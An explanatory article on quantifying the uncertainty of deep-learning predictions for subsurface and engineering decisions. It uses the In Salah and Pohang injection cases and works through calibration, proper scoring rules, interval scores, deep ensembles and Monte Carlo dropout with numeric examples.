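# Uncertainty quantification for deep learning in subsurface and engineering decisions

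## Why is a single predicted number not enough for a costly decision?

Uncertainty quantification means giving a numerical estimate of how far a prediction may be from the truth. For example, a surveyor might report a depth of 2,140 metres, give or take 15, or a forecaster might give a 70% chance of rain. Deep neural networks are layered mathematical functions that people fit to examples instead of writing by hand. Geologists and engineers now use them to find faults in seismic images (pictures of buried rock made from echoes), to replace slow simulations of flowing liquid or air, and to forecast when a machine will wear out. Most of these networks return a single answer with no tested estimate of its likely error.

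Drilling teams use predictions to choose where to put a well, operators of carbon dioxide stores use them to choose how fast to inject, and airlines use them to choose when to take an engine off the wing for overhaul. A drilled well can't be moved. An early overhaul wastes months of useful engine life, and a late one risks a failure in flight. *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited* (Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the underground decisions as costly or irreversible choices based on sparse data and an incomplete understanding of the physics. Outcomes also arrive slowly and have several causes that are hard to separate. A carbon dioxide store needs monitoring for centuries, so no research project will last long enough to check a forecast of its final state.

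The right decision can depend on how large a prediction's error is likely to be, as well as on the prediction itself. Suppose a network predicts that a certain injection rate will raise the pressure underground to 27 megapascals (MPa; 1 MPa is about ten times atmospheric pressure), and that the caprock, the sealing layer above the store, will fracture at 30 MPa. If the network's errors rarely exceed 1 MPa, the operator can go ahead. If errors of 5 MPa are common, the operator has reason to slow down or pay for another measurement.

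### In Salah and Pohang

Two injection projects show what can happen when people misjudge the subsurface. In both, the rock contained a structure whose effect nobody had established before injection began. Neither case is known to involve a neural network failure.

In 2004, BP, Sonatrach and Statoil began stripping carbon dioxide from natural gas at In Salah in Algeria and injecting it into a sandstone about 20 metres thick, nearly two kilometres down. *Monitoring and Modeling Caprock Integrity at the In Salah Carbon Dioxide Storage Site* (Vasco, Bissell and colleagues, 2018) reports that the investment was over 100 million dollars, that the plan was to store up to 17 million tonnes, and that the detailed effect of the existing fractures on flow was unknown at the start. That mattered because fluid moves slowly through the sandstone. When an operator injects into such rock at a constant rate,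 the pressure keeps climbing and can eventually overcome the stress that holds the caprock shut (Fu, Settgast and colleagues, *The Influence of Hydraulic Fracturing on Carbon Storage Performance*).

Pressure at the In Salah wells rose from about 18 to about 30 MPa, according to a flow simulation that Verdon, Kendall and colleagues (2013) cite in *Comparison of geomechanical deformation induced by megatonne-scale CO2 storage*. At Sleipner, a project of similar scale under the North Sea, the rise was probably less than 0.1 MPa, because the aquifer there is huge and very permeable. Satellite radar showed the ground at In Salah rising by about 2 centimetres in five years, in a double-lobed pattern above one of the wells. Analysts had to infer from this pattern what had happened in the rock below, and Verdon and colleagues warn that several different models can often account for the same uplift.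 The best fit was a fracture zone reaching 100 to 200 metres into a caprock 950 metres thick. In 2009 the project installed six underground microphones to detect small tremors, but only one gave usable data, which was too little to locate the tremors accurately. Specialists still describe the event differently. Fu and colleagues write that the injection induced fracturing, while Verdon and colleagues write that it appears to have reactivated an older fracture network.

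The operators suspended injection in June 2011 over concerns about the seal. By then they had stored 3.8 million tonnes, less than a quarter of the plan, and MIT's *In Salah Fact Sheet* records no leak. Verdon and colleagues judged that the fractures, well inside the caprock, posed no risk to the store at the time. So doubt about the seal halted injection at In Salah, though the seal may have been sound all along.

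At Pohang in South Korea, doubts about an enhanced geothermal project came too late. In such projects, engineers force water at high pressure into hot, nearly impermeable rock so that cracks connect two wells and water can carry heat between them. Ellsworth, Giardini and colleagues (2019), in *Triggering of the Pohang, Korea, Earthquake (Mw 5.5)*, examined the stress in the rock, the drilling records and the five high-pressure injections. They concluded that small earthquakes from injection into one of the wells had activated an unmapped fault, setting off the magnitude 5.5 earthquake of 15 November 2017.

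Nearly nine years later, the courts had not settled who was responsible for it. In July 2026, prosecutors appealed the acquittal of five people from the project. According to Lee (2026) in the Korean newspaper *Segye Ilbo*, they say the trial court accepted the causal link to injection but found no breach of the duty of care. Park (2026) reported in the newspaper *Etoday* that a court in a civil case held two public institutes jointly liable for their oversight and set the liability ratio at 30%, and that both have appealed. A further damages suit was before the Supreme Court in October, Choi (2026) wrote in the same paper.

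### What a neural network learns

A network learns from pairs. Each pair holds an input *x*, such as a strip of seismic image or an engine's temperature record, and the answer *y* that somebody has supplied for it, such as the position of a fault or the number of flights before failure. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until its outputs lie close to the supplied answers. He, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning*, write the quantity that training makes small as

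$$R_{emp}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} l(y_i, h(x_i))$$

where *h* is the network, *n* the number of pairs and *l* a measure of the gap between answer and output. The finished network is a fixed function: one input gives one output. Nothing in the formula yields an error estimate for a new input. An engineer can compute the average error on cases kept out of training, but that gives the same figure for an easy case and a hard one.

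A single number can also mislead when one input is compatible with several answers. If half the training examples with a given echo come from rock with 10% pore space and the other half from rock with 30%, a network that minimises squared error will predict 20%, a value that none of those examples has. From that prediction alone, a team looking for porous rock could not tell that 10% and 30% are equally likely.

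### Inverse problems and non-uniqueness

Computing the seismic echoes that a known arrangement of rock would produce is a forward problem, and physics gives a definite answer. Working back from the echoes to the rock is an *inverse problem*, which means inferring hidden causes from their measured effects. Inverse problems often suffer from *non-uniqueness*, which means that several different earth models fit the same measurements.

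The simplest case takes one line of arithmetic. When sound strikes a boundary between two layers head-on, the strength of the echo is

$$R = \frac{Z_2 - Z_1}{Z_2 + Z_1}$$

where *Z*, the impedance of a layer, is its density times the speed of sound in it. An upper layer with impedance 6 over a lower one with impedance 9 gives 3/15, or 0.2. An upper layer of 8 over a lower one of 12 gives 4/20, which is also 0.2. The echo fixes the contrast between the layers and leaves their actual values open.

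*Artificial Intelligence for Subsurface Imaging Understanding* (Dou, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of ten years of research, lists physical limits that add further ambiguity to real surveys. Instruments at the surface record the target from a restricted range of angles, the usable band of sound frequencies is narrow, which blurs fine detail, and noise hides part of the signal. The same seismic response can therefore fit several geological scenarios, and the problem is worst when the aim is to identify rock types or estimate their properties. For example, a strong echo may come from gas in a sandstone, which is worth drilling, or from a coal seam, which usually is not.

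Training a network does not remove this ambiguity. The network gives whichever answer, or blend of answers, was common in its training examples, so choosing those examples means making a geological assumption that may never be written down. Good examples are also scarce. Analysts can label real surveys by hand, but Dou and colleagues report that even experienced interpreters struggle to agree on the same data. Analysts can also generate artificial surveys from invented geology, where the right answer is known, but these contain a narrower range of structures than the earth does.

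### Aleatoric, epistemic and interpretational uncertainty

*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from noise or variability that more training data would not remove. Wind and traffic shake the ground during a seismic survey, and more surveys would not reveal the noise in this one. Two engines of the same type and age wear at different rates because of small differences in manufacture and in the weather they flew through. He and colleagues write an observation as *y = f(x) + ε(x)*, where *f* is the true relation and *ε* is the noise. The noise can depend on the input, so the error bar may need to be wider for a deep, faint reflection than for a shallow one.

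*Epistemic* uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. The unmapped fault at Pohang is a subsurface example, since it existed and could have been found. In engineering, a network trained on engines from temperate routes may forecast badly for an engine that has spent two years operating in desert dust, and records from other desert engines would improve the forecast. He et al. trace epistemic uncertainty to several sources: a network design that cannot represent the true relation, training that stops short of the best weights because data are limited, and new cases that differ from the old ones.

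Menke and colleagues add *interpretational* uncertainty, which arises when specialists read the same evidence differently or use the same word for different things. Two geologists may disagree on whether a seismic section shows two short faults or one long one, which can determine whether a reservoir leaks. In an engine workshop, one inspector may log a worn blade as eroded while another logs the same wear as corroded. Collecting more records from them would only repeat the disagreement. The inspectors would have to agree on definitions, or the analyst would have to keep both readings in the analysis.

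Whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on which measurements somebody is willing to buy. For a network given only seismic images, non-uniqueness behaves like aleatoric uncertainty, because training on more image-and-answer pairs of the same type does not remove it. For the company that owns the prospect, the same uncertainty is epistemic, because a well through the target would resolve much of it. An estimate that combines both kinds into one number does not help the company decide which measurements to buy.

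### Intervals, coverage and calibration

A *prediction interval* is the usual way to state uncertainty about a quantity such as pressure or remaining engine life. It is a range that should contain the true value with a given probability, such as 95%. *Coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. Menke and colleagues explain that if 90% intervals contain only 60% of the pressure readings held out for testing, they are too narrow, and the operator should recalibrate them and reassess the risk of breaching the pressure limit before relying on them. *Calibration*, more generally, is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Intervals also need *sharpness*, meaning they should be narrow, because a range from 0 to 1,000 MPa would cover every pressure reading but would be too wide to be useful.

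*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those it is used in. The shift would be severe if a pressure model fitted to storage sites like Sleipner were applied at In Salah. Its prediction intervals could have excellent coverage at sites like Sleipner but fail at In Salah, with no warning in the output.

### Why a score of 0.9 is not a 90% chance

Networks that sort inputs into classes, fault or no fault for example, seem to escape the problem, because they attach a score between 0 and 1 to each class. The score comes from a formula called softmax. The network computes a raw number *z* for each class, and softmax turns these into

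$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The formula guarantees that the scores are positive and add up to one, but not that about 80 of every 100 predictions with a score of 0.8 will be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) sets out this test of calibration.

Guo and colleagues compared a small five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on photographs in 100 classes. The small network's average score closely matched its accuracy. The large network was right more often, but it was overconfident, meaning its scores ran well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues linked this to the training loss, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the score on the correct class. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by pushing the scores closer to 1, and it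 does. During part of one training run, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on those images got worse, so the network's probabilities became less reliable even as its classifications improved. They did not claim causality, but the problem grew with depth and width and shrank with stronger weight decay, a standard way to limit the size of the weights.

One remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides the network's raw outputs by a constant *T* fitted on held-out examples. If the raw output for fault is 4 higher than the one for no fault, softmax gives the fault a score of 0.98. With *T* = 2, the difference shrinks to 2 and the score to 0.88. The winning class stays the same, so accuracy does not change. An unscaled score can therefore rank locations usefully from more to less fault-like and still be wrong as a probability.

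*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) found that some families of networks are underconfident, meaning their confidence scores are lower than their accuracy. Distribution shift tends to raise scores relative to accuracy, which partly offsets the underconfidence and can make these networks look better calibrated. Once temperature scaling had removed this bias, calibration error rose with shift for all the models.

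Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer image networks and found them all underconfident on familiar data. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of test photographs correctly, but its confidence scores differed from its accuracy by 0.094 on average. Temperature scaling cut the gap to 0.016. On heavily corrupted photographs, though, the same correction made the calibration of another network, EVA, worse. Temperature scaling fits *T* to held-out examples and does not adjust it when conditions change.

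*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) repeats the warning against overconfidence for current networks, including transformers. But an engineer can no longer assume that a raw score is too high, and lowering every score would have made ConvNeXt's worse. Results on photographs also may not hold for other images. On four medical image collections, Hekler and colleagues found that older and newer convolutional networks, which scan an image with small repeated filters, were better calibrated than transformers. The photographs had not shown this pattern. Seismic images resemble photographs even less than X-rays do, so scores for seismic faults need to be tested on seismic data.

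## How is a stated uncertainty checked against what happens?

A single outcome rarely shows that a stated probability was wrong. If a network gives a spot on a seismic section a 70% chance of lying on a fault and a well finds no fault there, 70% may still have been right. Analysts therefore compare many predictions with many outcomes. They use different measures for probabilities, intervals and whole distributions, and each misses something.

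### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

To draw a *reliability diagram*, an analyst sorts predictions into bins by score (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots the share of correct predictions in each bin against the bin's average score. Suppose 1,000 predictions score between 0.7 and 0.8, with an average of 0.75, and 600 of them are right. That bin's point is at 0.60, below the diagonal line where score and frequency agree, so the network is overconfident in that range. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a reader cannot tell whether a wide gap comes from five predictions or five million.

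*Expected calibration error* (ECE) averages the gaps and gives fuller bins more weight:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here *B_m* is the set of predictions in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of predictions, *acc* is the share of the bin's predictions that were right, and *conf* is their average score. The bin above has a gap of 0.15, so it adds 0.015 if it holds a tenth of all predictions. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the *maximum calibration error*, which is the largest gap in any bin.

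Overconfident and underconfident predictions can cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.8 to 100 predictions from a clean survey, of which 95 are right, and to 100 from a noisy survey, of which 65 are right. Together, 160 of the 200 are right, which is exactly 80%, so the gap is zero. A forecaster with no skill can also reach a perfect expected calibration error (ECE). If faults fill 3% of a seismic volume, stating a 3% chance of a fault at every point is perfectly calibrated but does not help in placing a well.

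### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* turns one forecast and one outcome into a number, so that an analyst can average the numbers and compare forecasters. For yes-or-no events, two rules are standard. With *p* as the stated probability and *y* as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, they are the *Brier score* and the *negative log-likelihood*:

$$Brier = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i - y_i)^2 \qquad NLL = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\bigl[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\bigr]$$

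Lower is better for both the Brier score and the negative log-likelihood, but they differ most on confident mistakes. If a network gives a real fault a probability of 0.01, the Brier penalty is 0.98, and at 0.0001 it is 0.9998. The negative log-likelihood doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, and is infinite at a probability of zero. The Brier score therefore barely separates "unlikely" from "practically impossible", a distinction that matters for a leak. The negative log-likelihood does separate them, but one bad prediction can dominate its average.

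Both rules are *proper*. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, state the condition as

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(P,Q)$$

where *S(P,Q)* is the average penalty for a forecaster who states *P* when outcomes follow *Q*. Nobody can expect a lower penalty by stating something other than what they believe. If the honest forecast is the only one that reaches the minimum, the rule is *strictly proper*.

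A few lines of arithmetic show why hedging fails under the Brier score. Suppose a geologist believes that a seal has a 30% chance of leaking and is deciding what probability *p* to report. The expected penalty is

$$0.3(1-p)^2 + 0.7p^2 = (p-0.3)^2 + 0.21$$

If a geologist believes a seal has a 30% chance of failing, the squared score (*p* − *y*)² gives an expected penalty of 0.21 for reporting 30%, 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting zero. Here *p* is the reported probability, and *y* is 1 if the seal fails and 0 if it holds. The honest report therefore has the lowest expected penalty. Under the absolute score |*p* − *y*|, reporting 30% has an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting zero has one of 0.30, so the geologist does best by declaring the seal safe. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute score as its example of an improper rule.

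*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) notes that strictly proper rules are preferable even when no human forecaster is involved, as when an analyst uses a score to choose a model's parameters. This applies to neural networks too, since an improper score would steer the choice of parameters towards distorted probabilities.

Contest organisers have used improper scoring rules. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Until the 2018/2019 season, it used a log score that also gave credit for probability placed on outcomes near the true one. Practitioners found this score easier to interpret, but it is improper. Cutting off the ordinary log score at −10, to avoid infinite penalties, also makes it improper.

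Waghmare and Ziegel write the average of a proper score as miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. Discrimination measures how much better the forecasts separate cases than the overall frequency does, and uncertainty measures the difficulty of the problem itself. The forecaster who says 3% everywhere has zero miscalibration and zero discrimination, so the Brier score of 0.029 is all uncertainty.

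### When faults fill 3% of the volume

That 0.029 looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1, but the forecaster has found nothing. Mosser and Zabihi Naeini (2021), in *Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks for Geophysical Applications*, note that faults often make up only a few percent of the samples in a seismic volume, so any average over all samples mostly describes the background.

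Take a volume of one million samples, 30,000 of them on faults. A network calls 980,000 samples background, and its average score there differs from its accuracy by only 0.002. It calls the other 20,000 faults, with an average score of 0.90, but only 12,000 of those calls are right, a gap of 0.30. The expected calibration error is

$$0.98 \times 0.002 + 0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.008$$

That figure alone would give a reader too much trust in the network, which missed 18,000 of the 30,000 fault samples and was wrong in four in ten of its fault calls. In Mosser and Zabihi Naeini's tests on artificial volumes, four of five networks had errors below 0.01, but the faults they predicted overlapped the true ones by only 51% to 55%.

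The maximum calibration error would reveal the gap of 0.30 in this example, as would an ECE computed only over samples that the network classifies as faults. Menke and colleagues add that false-alarm and missed-detection rates should be checked separately at the threshold used for decisions. Another common remedy is a *skill score*, which measures improvement over a reference forecast such as the constant 3%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For the Brier skill score, the gain from hedging shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows, but subsurface projects rarely have many.

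### Ten pressure intervals by hand

For a quantity such as pressure, the usual checks are coverage and *normalised width*:

$$Coverage = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[l_i \le y_i \le u_i] \qquad Width = \frac{1}{nR}\sum_i (u_i - l_i)$$

Here *l* and *u* are the ends of an interval, *y* is the true value and *R* is the range of the true values in the data. The symbol **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Dividing by *R* lets an analyst compare results in different units, such as megapascals and flight hours, but *R* is known only after the outcomes are observed.

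The *Winkler score*, or interval score, combines the two. For an interval that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, it is

$$W = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}[y<l] + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}[y>u]$$

The interval score penalizes each interval by its width. If the true value falls outside the interval, the penalty increases by 2/α times the distance between the value and the nearest bound. For 90% intervals, α is 0.1, so each megapascal of that distance adds 20 to the penalty.

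Suppose a model gives ten 90% intervals for pressure, each 2 MPa wide, and the true pressures range from 18 to 30 MPa. Six fall inside their intervals, so coverage is 60%. The other four fall outside by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 MPa, a total of 2.0 MPa. The penalty is 20 times that total, or 40 MPa. Adding the 20 MPa of interval widths gives 60 MPa, so the average score over the ten intervals is 6.0 MPa. The table shows what happens when the analyst stretches all ten intervals equally at both ends, or replaces each with a range from 0 to 60 MPa.

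| Interval width (MPa) | True values inside | Coverage | Normalised width | Average Winkler score (MPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 6 of 10 | 60% | 0.17 | 6.0 |
| 3.0 | 8 of 10 | 80% | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| 3.4 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 4.0 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 0.33 | 4.0 |
| 60 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 5.0 | 60 |

The last row has 100% coverage but is useless to an operator, and its Winkler score is by far the worst. The best score is at 90% coverage, the intervals' stated level, as expected for a proper score.

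Coverage and width can mislead even when an analyst reads them together. Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods for constructing 95% intervals on an artificial series, with 100,000 forecasts each. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. The method with the narrowest intervals, 3.79 wide on average, had a worse interval score (10.64) than one with an average width of 4.00 (9.55). Its average width was smaller because its intervals shrank to a single point exactly when the series was most variable.

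A method can get a good Winkler score despite many small misses if its intervals are narrow. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, found that the method with the best average Winkler rank under moderate shift covered only 81% of cases with its 95% intervals. An engineer who needs 95% coverage therefore has to check coverage as well as the Winkler score.

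### Scoring a whole distribution

Many methods produce a full distribution, or a set of sample predictions that stands for one. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) compares that distribution with the outcome:

$$CRPS(F,y) = \int \bigl(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[y \le x]\bigr)^2 dx$$

*F(x)* is the stated probability that the true value is at most *x*, so the formula adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. With samples, the calculation simplifies to the average distance from the samples to the truth, minus half the average distance between pairs of samples, including each sample paired with itself. If three networks predict 26, 27 and 28 MPa and the truth is 28, the score is 1.0 − 0.44 = 0.56 MPa. A single prediction of 27 MPa would have scored 1.0 MPa, its absolute error. The CRPS therefore scores single predictions and distributions on the same scale, in the units of the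 predicted quantity.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is more forgiving than the log score when the truth lies far from the forecast. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a case count that turned out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and the second has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The log score favours the first, which gave 190 slightly more probability. A weighted sum of interval scores that approximates the CRPS favours the second, because its values lie closer to 190. The choice of score depends on the decision, and Bracher and colleagues suggest the log score where a single misguided forecast could have severe consequences. Waghmare and Ziegel note that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited outcomes.

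A *rank histogram* shows how a predicted distribution is wrong, which a single score cannot. For each case, the analyst sorts the sample predictions from lowest to highest and records where the true value falls among them. With five predictions, there are six possible places. If the true value behaves like one more sample, it falls in each place equally often and the histogram is flat. A U shape usually means that the predictions are too close together, a hump means that they are too spread out, and a slope means that they are too high or too low.

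*Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) warns that a U shape can also come from errors that change direction with conditions, and that unreliable forecasts can produce a flat histogram. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) demonstrated the flat case in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, using four simulated forecasters and 10,000 outcomes. One knew the current state of the simulated weather and forecast it perfectly. Another ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution, and the other two made deliberate errors. All four histograms were essentially flat. The CRPS separates the perfect forecaster from the one who ignores the weather, with expected scores of 0.56 and 0.80. Gneiting and colleagues conclude that a forecaster should aim for the sharpest distributions that are still calibrated.

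### Coverage in the worst group

Coverage is an average, so good results in easy cases can offset failures in hard ones. Suppose an analyst tests 90% pressure intervals on 100 readings. The intervals contain 76 of the 80 readings in undisturbed rock and 14 of the 20 near a fault. Overall coverage is 90%, but it is only 70% near the fault, where an operator most needs the interval.

*Worst-subgroup coverage* is the lowest coverage in any of a set of groups that the analyst defines in advance:

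$$Coverage_{min} = \min_g \Pr\bigl(Y \in C(X) \mid G = g\bigr)$$

Here *C(X)* is the interval for input *X* and *G* is the group the case belongs to. For jet engines, Lawal and colleagues group cases by remaining life, because maintenance decisions depend on the engines close to failure. They tested a deep ensemble, which uses the disagreement among several networks as its uncertainty estimate. Under moderate shift, its 95% intervals covered 91% of cases on average and 81% in the worst subgroup. No method can guarantee correct coverage for every input from a finite sample, so they use coverage in the worst group as a practical substitute.

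The measure depends on choosing the right groups, and it is noisy when groups are small. Lawal and colleagues require at least 15 test points per group. Even with perfectly calibrated 90% intervals, the worst of five groups of 15 would typically have about 80% coverage by chance.

### Twenty wells against a season of weather

All these measures need outcomes, and the subsurface supplies few. The sampling error of a coverage estimate from *n* independent cases is

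$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

where *c* is the true coverage. For 90% intervals and 20 wells this is √(0.09/20), or 6.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated method will show anything from 16 to 20 wells inside its intervals about 96% of the time. A method whose real coverage is 75% will also reach 16 or more in about 41% of such tests, so 20 wells often cannot tell the two apart. Gross failures are easier to catch. Sound 90% intervals would contain six or fewer of ten true values only about 1% of the time. Bringing the sampling error down to one point would take 900 wells.

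Weather forecasters can check their stated uncertainty against far more outcomes than well operators can. Gneiting and Raftery tested pressure forecasts for the Pacific Northwest of North America against 16,015 records from six months. The error of a 90% coverage estimate would be 0.24 points if those records were independent, but neighbouring stations share the same weather on a given day. Even if each of the 182 days counted as only one outcome, the error would be 2.2 points, a third of the figure for 20 wells. An operator drilling five wells a year would need 36 years to collect 182 outcomes, and the model, the field and the instruments would all change in that time.

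Wells in one field also share geology, so 20 wells may provide fewer than 20 independent cases. Taking thousands of readings in each well does little to help. Lawal and colleagues saw this effect in jet engine data. When they set interval widths using sensor readings from engines the model had trained on, coverage on new engines was 2 to 6 points lower than when they used whole engines kept out of training.

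Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to check. If none of 20 storage sites leaks, that result is still consistent with a leak probability as high as 14% per site, at the 95% confidence level. Artificial surveys can provide any number of test cases, but Mosser and Zabihi Naeini warn that tests on them are biased towards optimism because real surveys may be more varied.

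## How do ensembles and Bayesian approximations estimate uncertainty?

Most ways of estimating a neural network's error rely on the fact that many different settings of its weights fit the training examples about equally well but give different answers on new inputs. The more those answers differ, the less the training data constrain the prediction.

### The integral over all possible weights

Bayesian statistics turns this idea into a formula. The analyst first chooses a *prior*, *p(w)*, which is a probability distribution over the weights *w* before any data come in. It is typically a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on zero. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data *D* to give the *posterior*, the distribution after the data:

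$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\,p(w)}{\int p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\,dw}$$

Here *p(D|w)* is the probability of the training answers if the weights are *w*. The prediction for a new input *x* is then an average over every possible network, and each network counts in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\,p(w \mid D)\,dw$$

A *Bayesian neural network* keeps a distribution over its weights instead of a single fixed set. Ordinary training with weight decay finds only one peak of the posterior distribution and does not average predictions over the whole distribution.

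Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size. Trying ten values for each of three weights takes 1,000 combinations, but a million weights would take 10 to the power of 1,000,000. The denominator in Bayes' rule is also an integral over all the weights, so an analyst cannot compute the posterior probability of even one set of weights. Sampling weights at random does not help either, because almost all random weights fit the data very badly.

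Markov chain Monte Carlo methods avoid computing the denominator in Bayes' rule. They move through the space of weights in small steps and need only the ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring points. Given enough steps, they visit each region in proportion to its posterior probability. The best-known version needs the gradient over the whole training set at every step, which Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) call intractable for modern networks in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. A few researchers have run it anyway to get a reference posterior. Approximations that need less computation often differ substantially from this reference, according to Gillis and Trappenberg's (2026) survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*.

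Practical methods therefore average over a small number *T* of networks:

$$p(y \mid x, D) \approx \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y \mid x, w_t)$$

The methods differ in where they get their sets of weights. The training loss can be pictured as a landscape in which low ground represents weights that fit well. A large network's landscape has many valleys separated by high ridges, and networks from different valleys can fit the same examples in different ways. Some methods sample weights from several valleys, while others sample within just one.

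### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is the same network trained several times. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) gave the standard recipe in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on the full data set, with the examples shuffled into a different order. The paper's default was five networks. In its experiments, training each network on a random resample of the data, a common technique with decision trees, gave worse results. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

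Each network has two outputs for a quantity such as porosity (the share of a rock that is pore space). They are a mean *μ* and a variance *σ²*, which stands for the noise. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian:

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}$$

A large *σ²* reduces the penalty for an error but increases the first term of the loss. Over a group of similar inputs, the loss is lowest when *σ²* equals the average squared error. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that inputs with a large predicted variance have less influence on training, so a region that the network fits badly early on may stay badly fitted.

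At prediction time, an ensemble runs each network once, with no randomness. Five networks need five times the training, storage and prediction computation of one. Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the method's success to the loss landscape, where networks from different random starts end up in different valleys, so their disagreement reflects several distinct ways of fitting the data. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes an engineering example, with ten complete trainings of a network that stands in for a car-crash simulator. Its error band extends two standard deviations of the ten predictions on either side of their mean.

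### Five porosity predictions

Suppose five networks predict the porosity of a sandstone at a planned well as 18, 20, 21, 19 and 22%, and each gives a noise standard deviation of 2 percentage points. For an ensemble of *M* networks with average prediction *μ\**, the total variance has two parts:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

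The average prediction is 20%. Every noise variance is 2², so the aleatoric variance is 4. The five predictions differ from the average by −2, 0, 1, −1 and 2. The squares of these differences sum to 10, so the epistemic variance is 10/5 = 2. The total variance is 6, which gives a standard deviation of 2.45. Treating the combined distribution as a single Gaussian, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues do, gives a 95% interval of 20 ± 1.96 × 2.45, or about 15.2 to 24.8%.

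Even if more training examples removed all the disagreement, the half-width of the interval would fall only from 4.8 points to 3.9. Less noisy measurements could reduce it more.

Five networks are a small sample of those that training could have produced, so the estimate of the epistemic part is itself uncertain. If predictions from different random starts follow a Gaussian, these five give a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 20.6 for the true variance. The half-width of the porosity interval could then range from 4.3 to 9.7 points. Gillis and Trappenberg report diminishing returns beyond five networks, but an engineer who needs an accurate interval width has a reason to train more.

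### Monte Carlo dropout and concrete dropout

Dropout is a training technique that reduces overfitting by switching off a random fraction of a network's units at each step. Normally all the units are on when the network makes predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout active during prediction, so that each run uses a different random subset of units and gives a slightly different answer. The uncertainty estimate is the variance of these answers plus a constant for noise. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout and weight decay moves a restricted distribution over the weights, in which random columns of the weight matrices are zero, towards the posterior of a related Bayesian model.

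Monte Carlo dropout is attractive because it takes little computation. An engineer trains one network, or takes an existing one that already used dropout, and runs it *T* times. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 runs for their plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate.

The main objection to Monte Carlo dropout is that the dropout rate largely sets the size of the error bar. Suppose a network predicts a porosity of 20% by summing 100 units that contribute 0.2 percentage points each, and that the remaining units are scaled up to compensate when others are dropped. Dropping each unit with a probability of 10% gives the prediction a standard deviation of 0.67 points, and a probability of 50% gives 2 points. With the same weights, these figures would be identical whether the training set held ten wells or ten thousand. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that any sensible approximation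 to a posterior has to depend on the training data, and that dropout at an untuned rate is better understood as an ensemble of networks that share weights.

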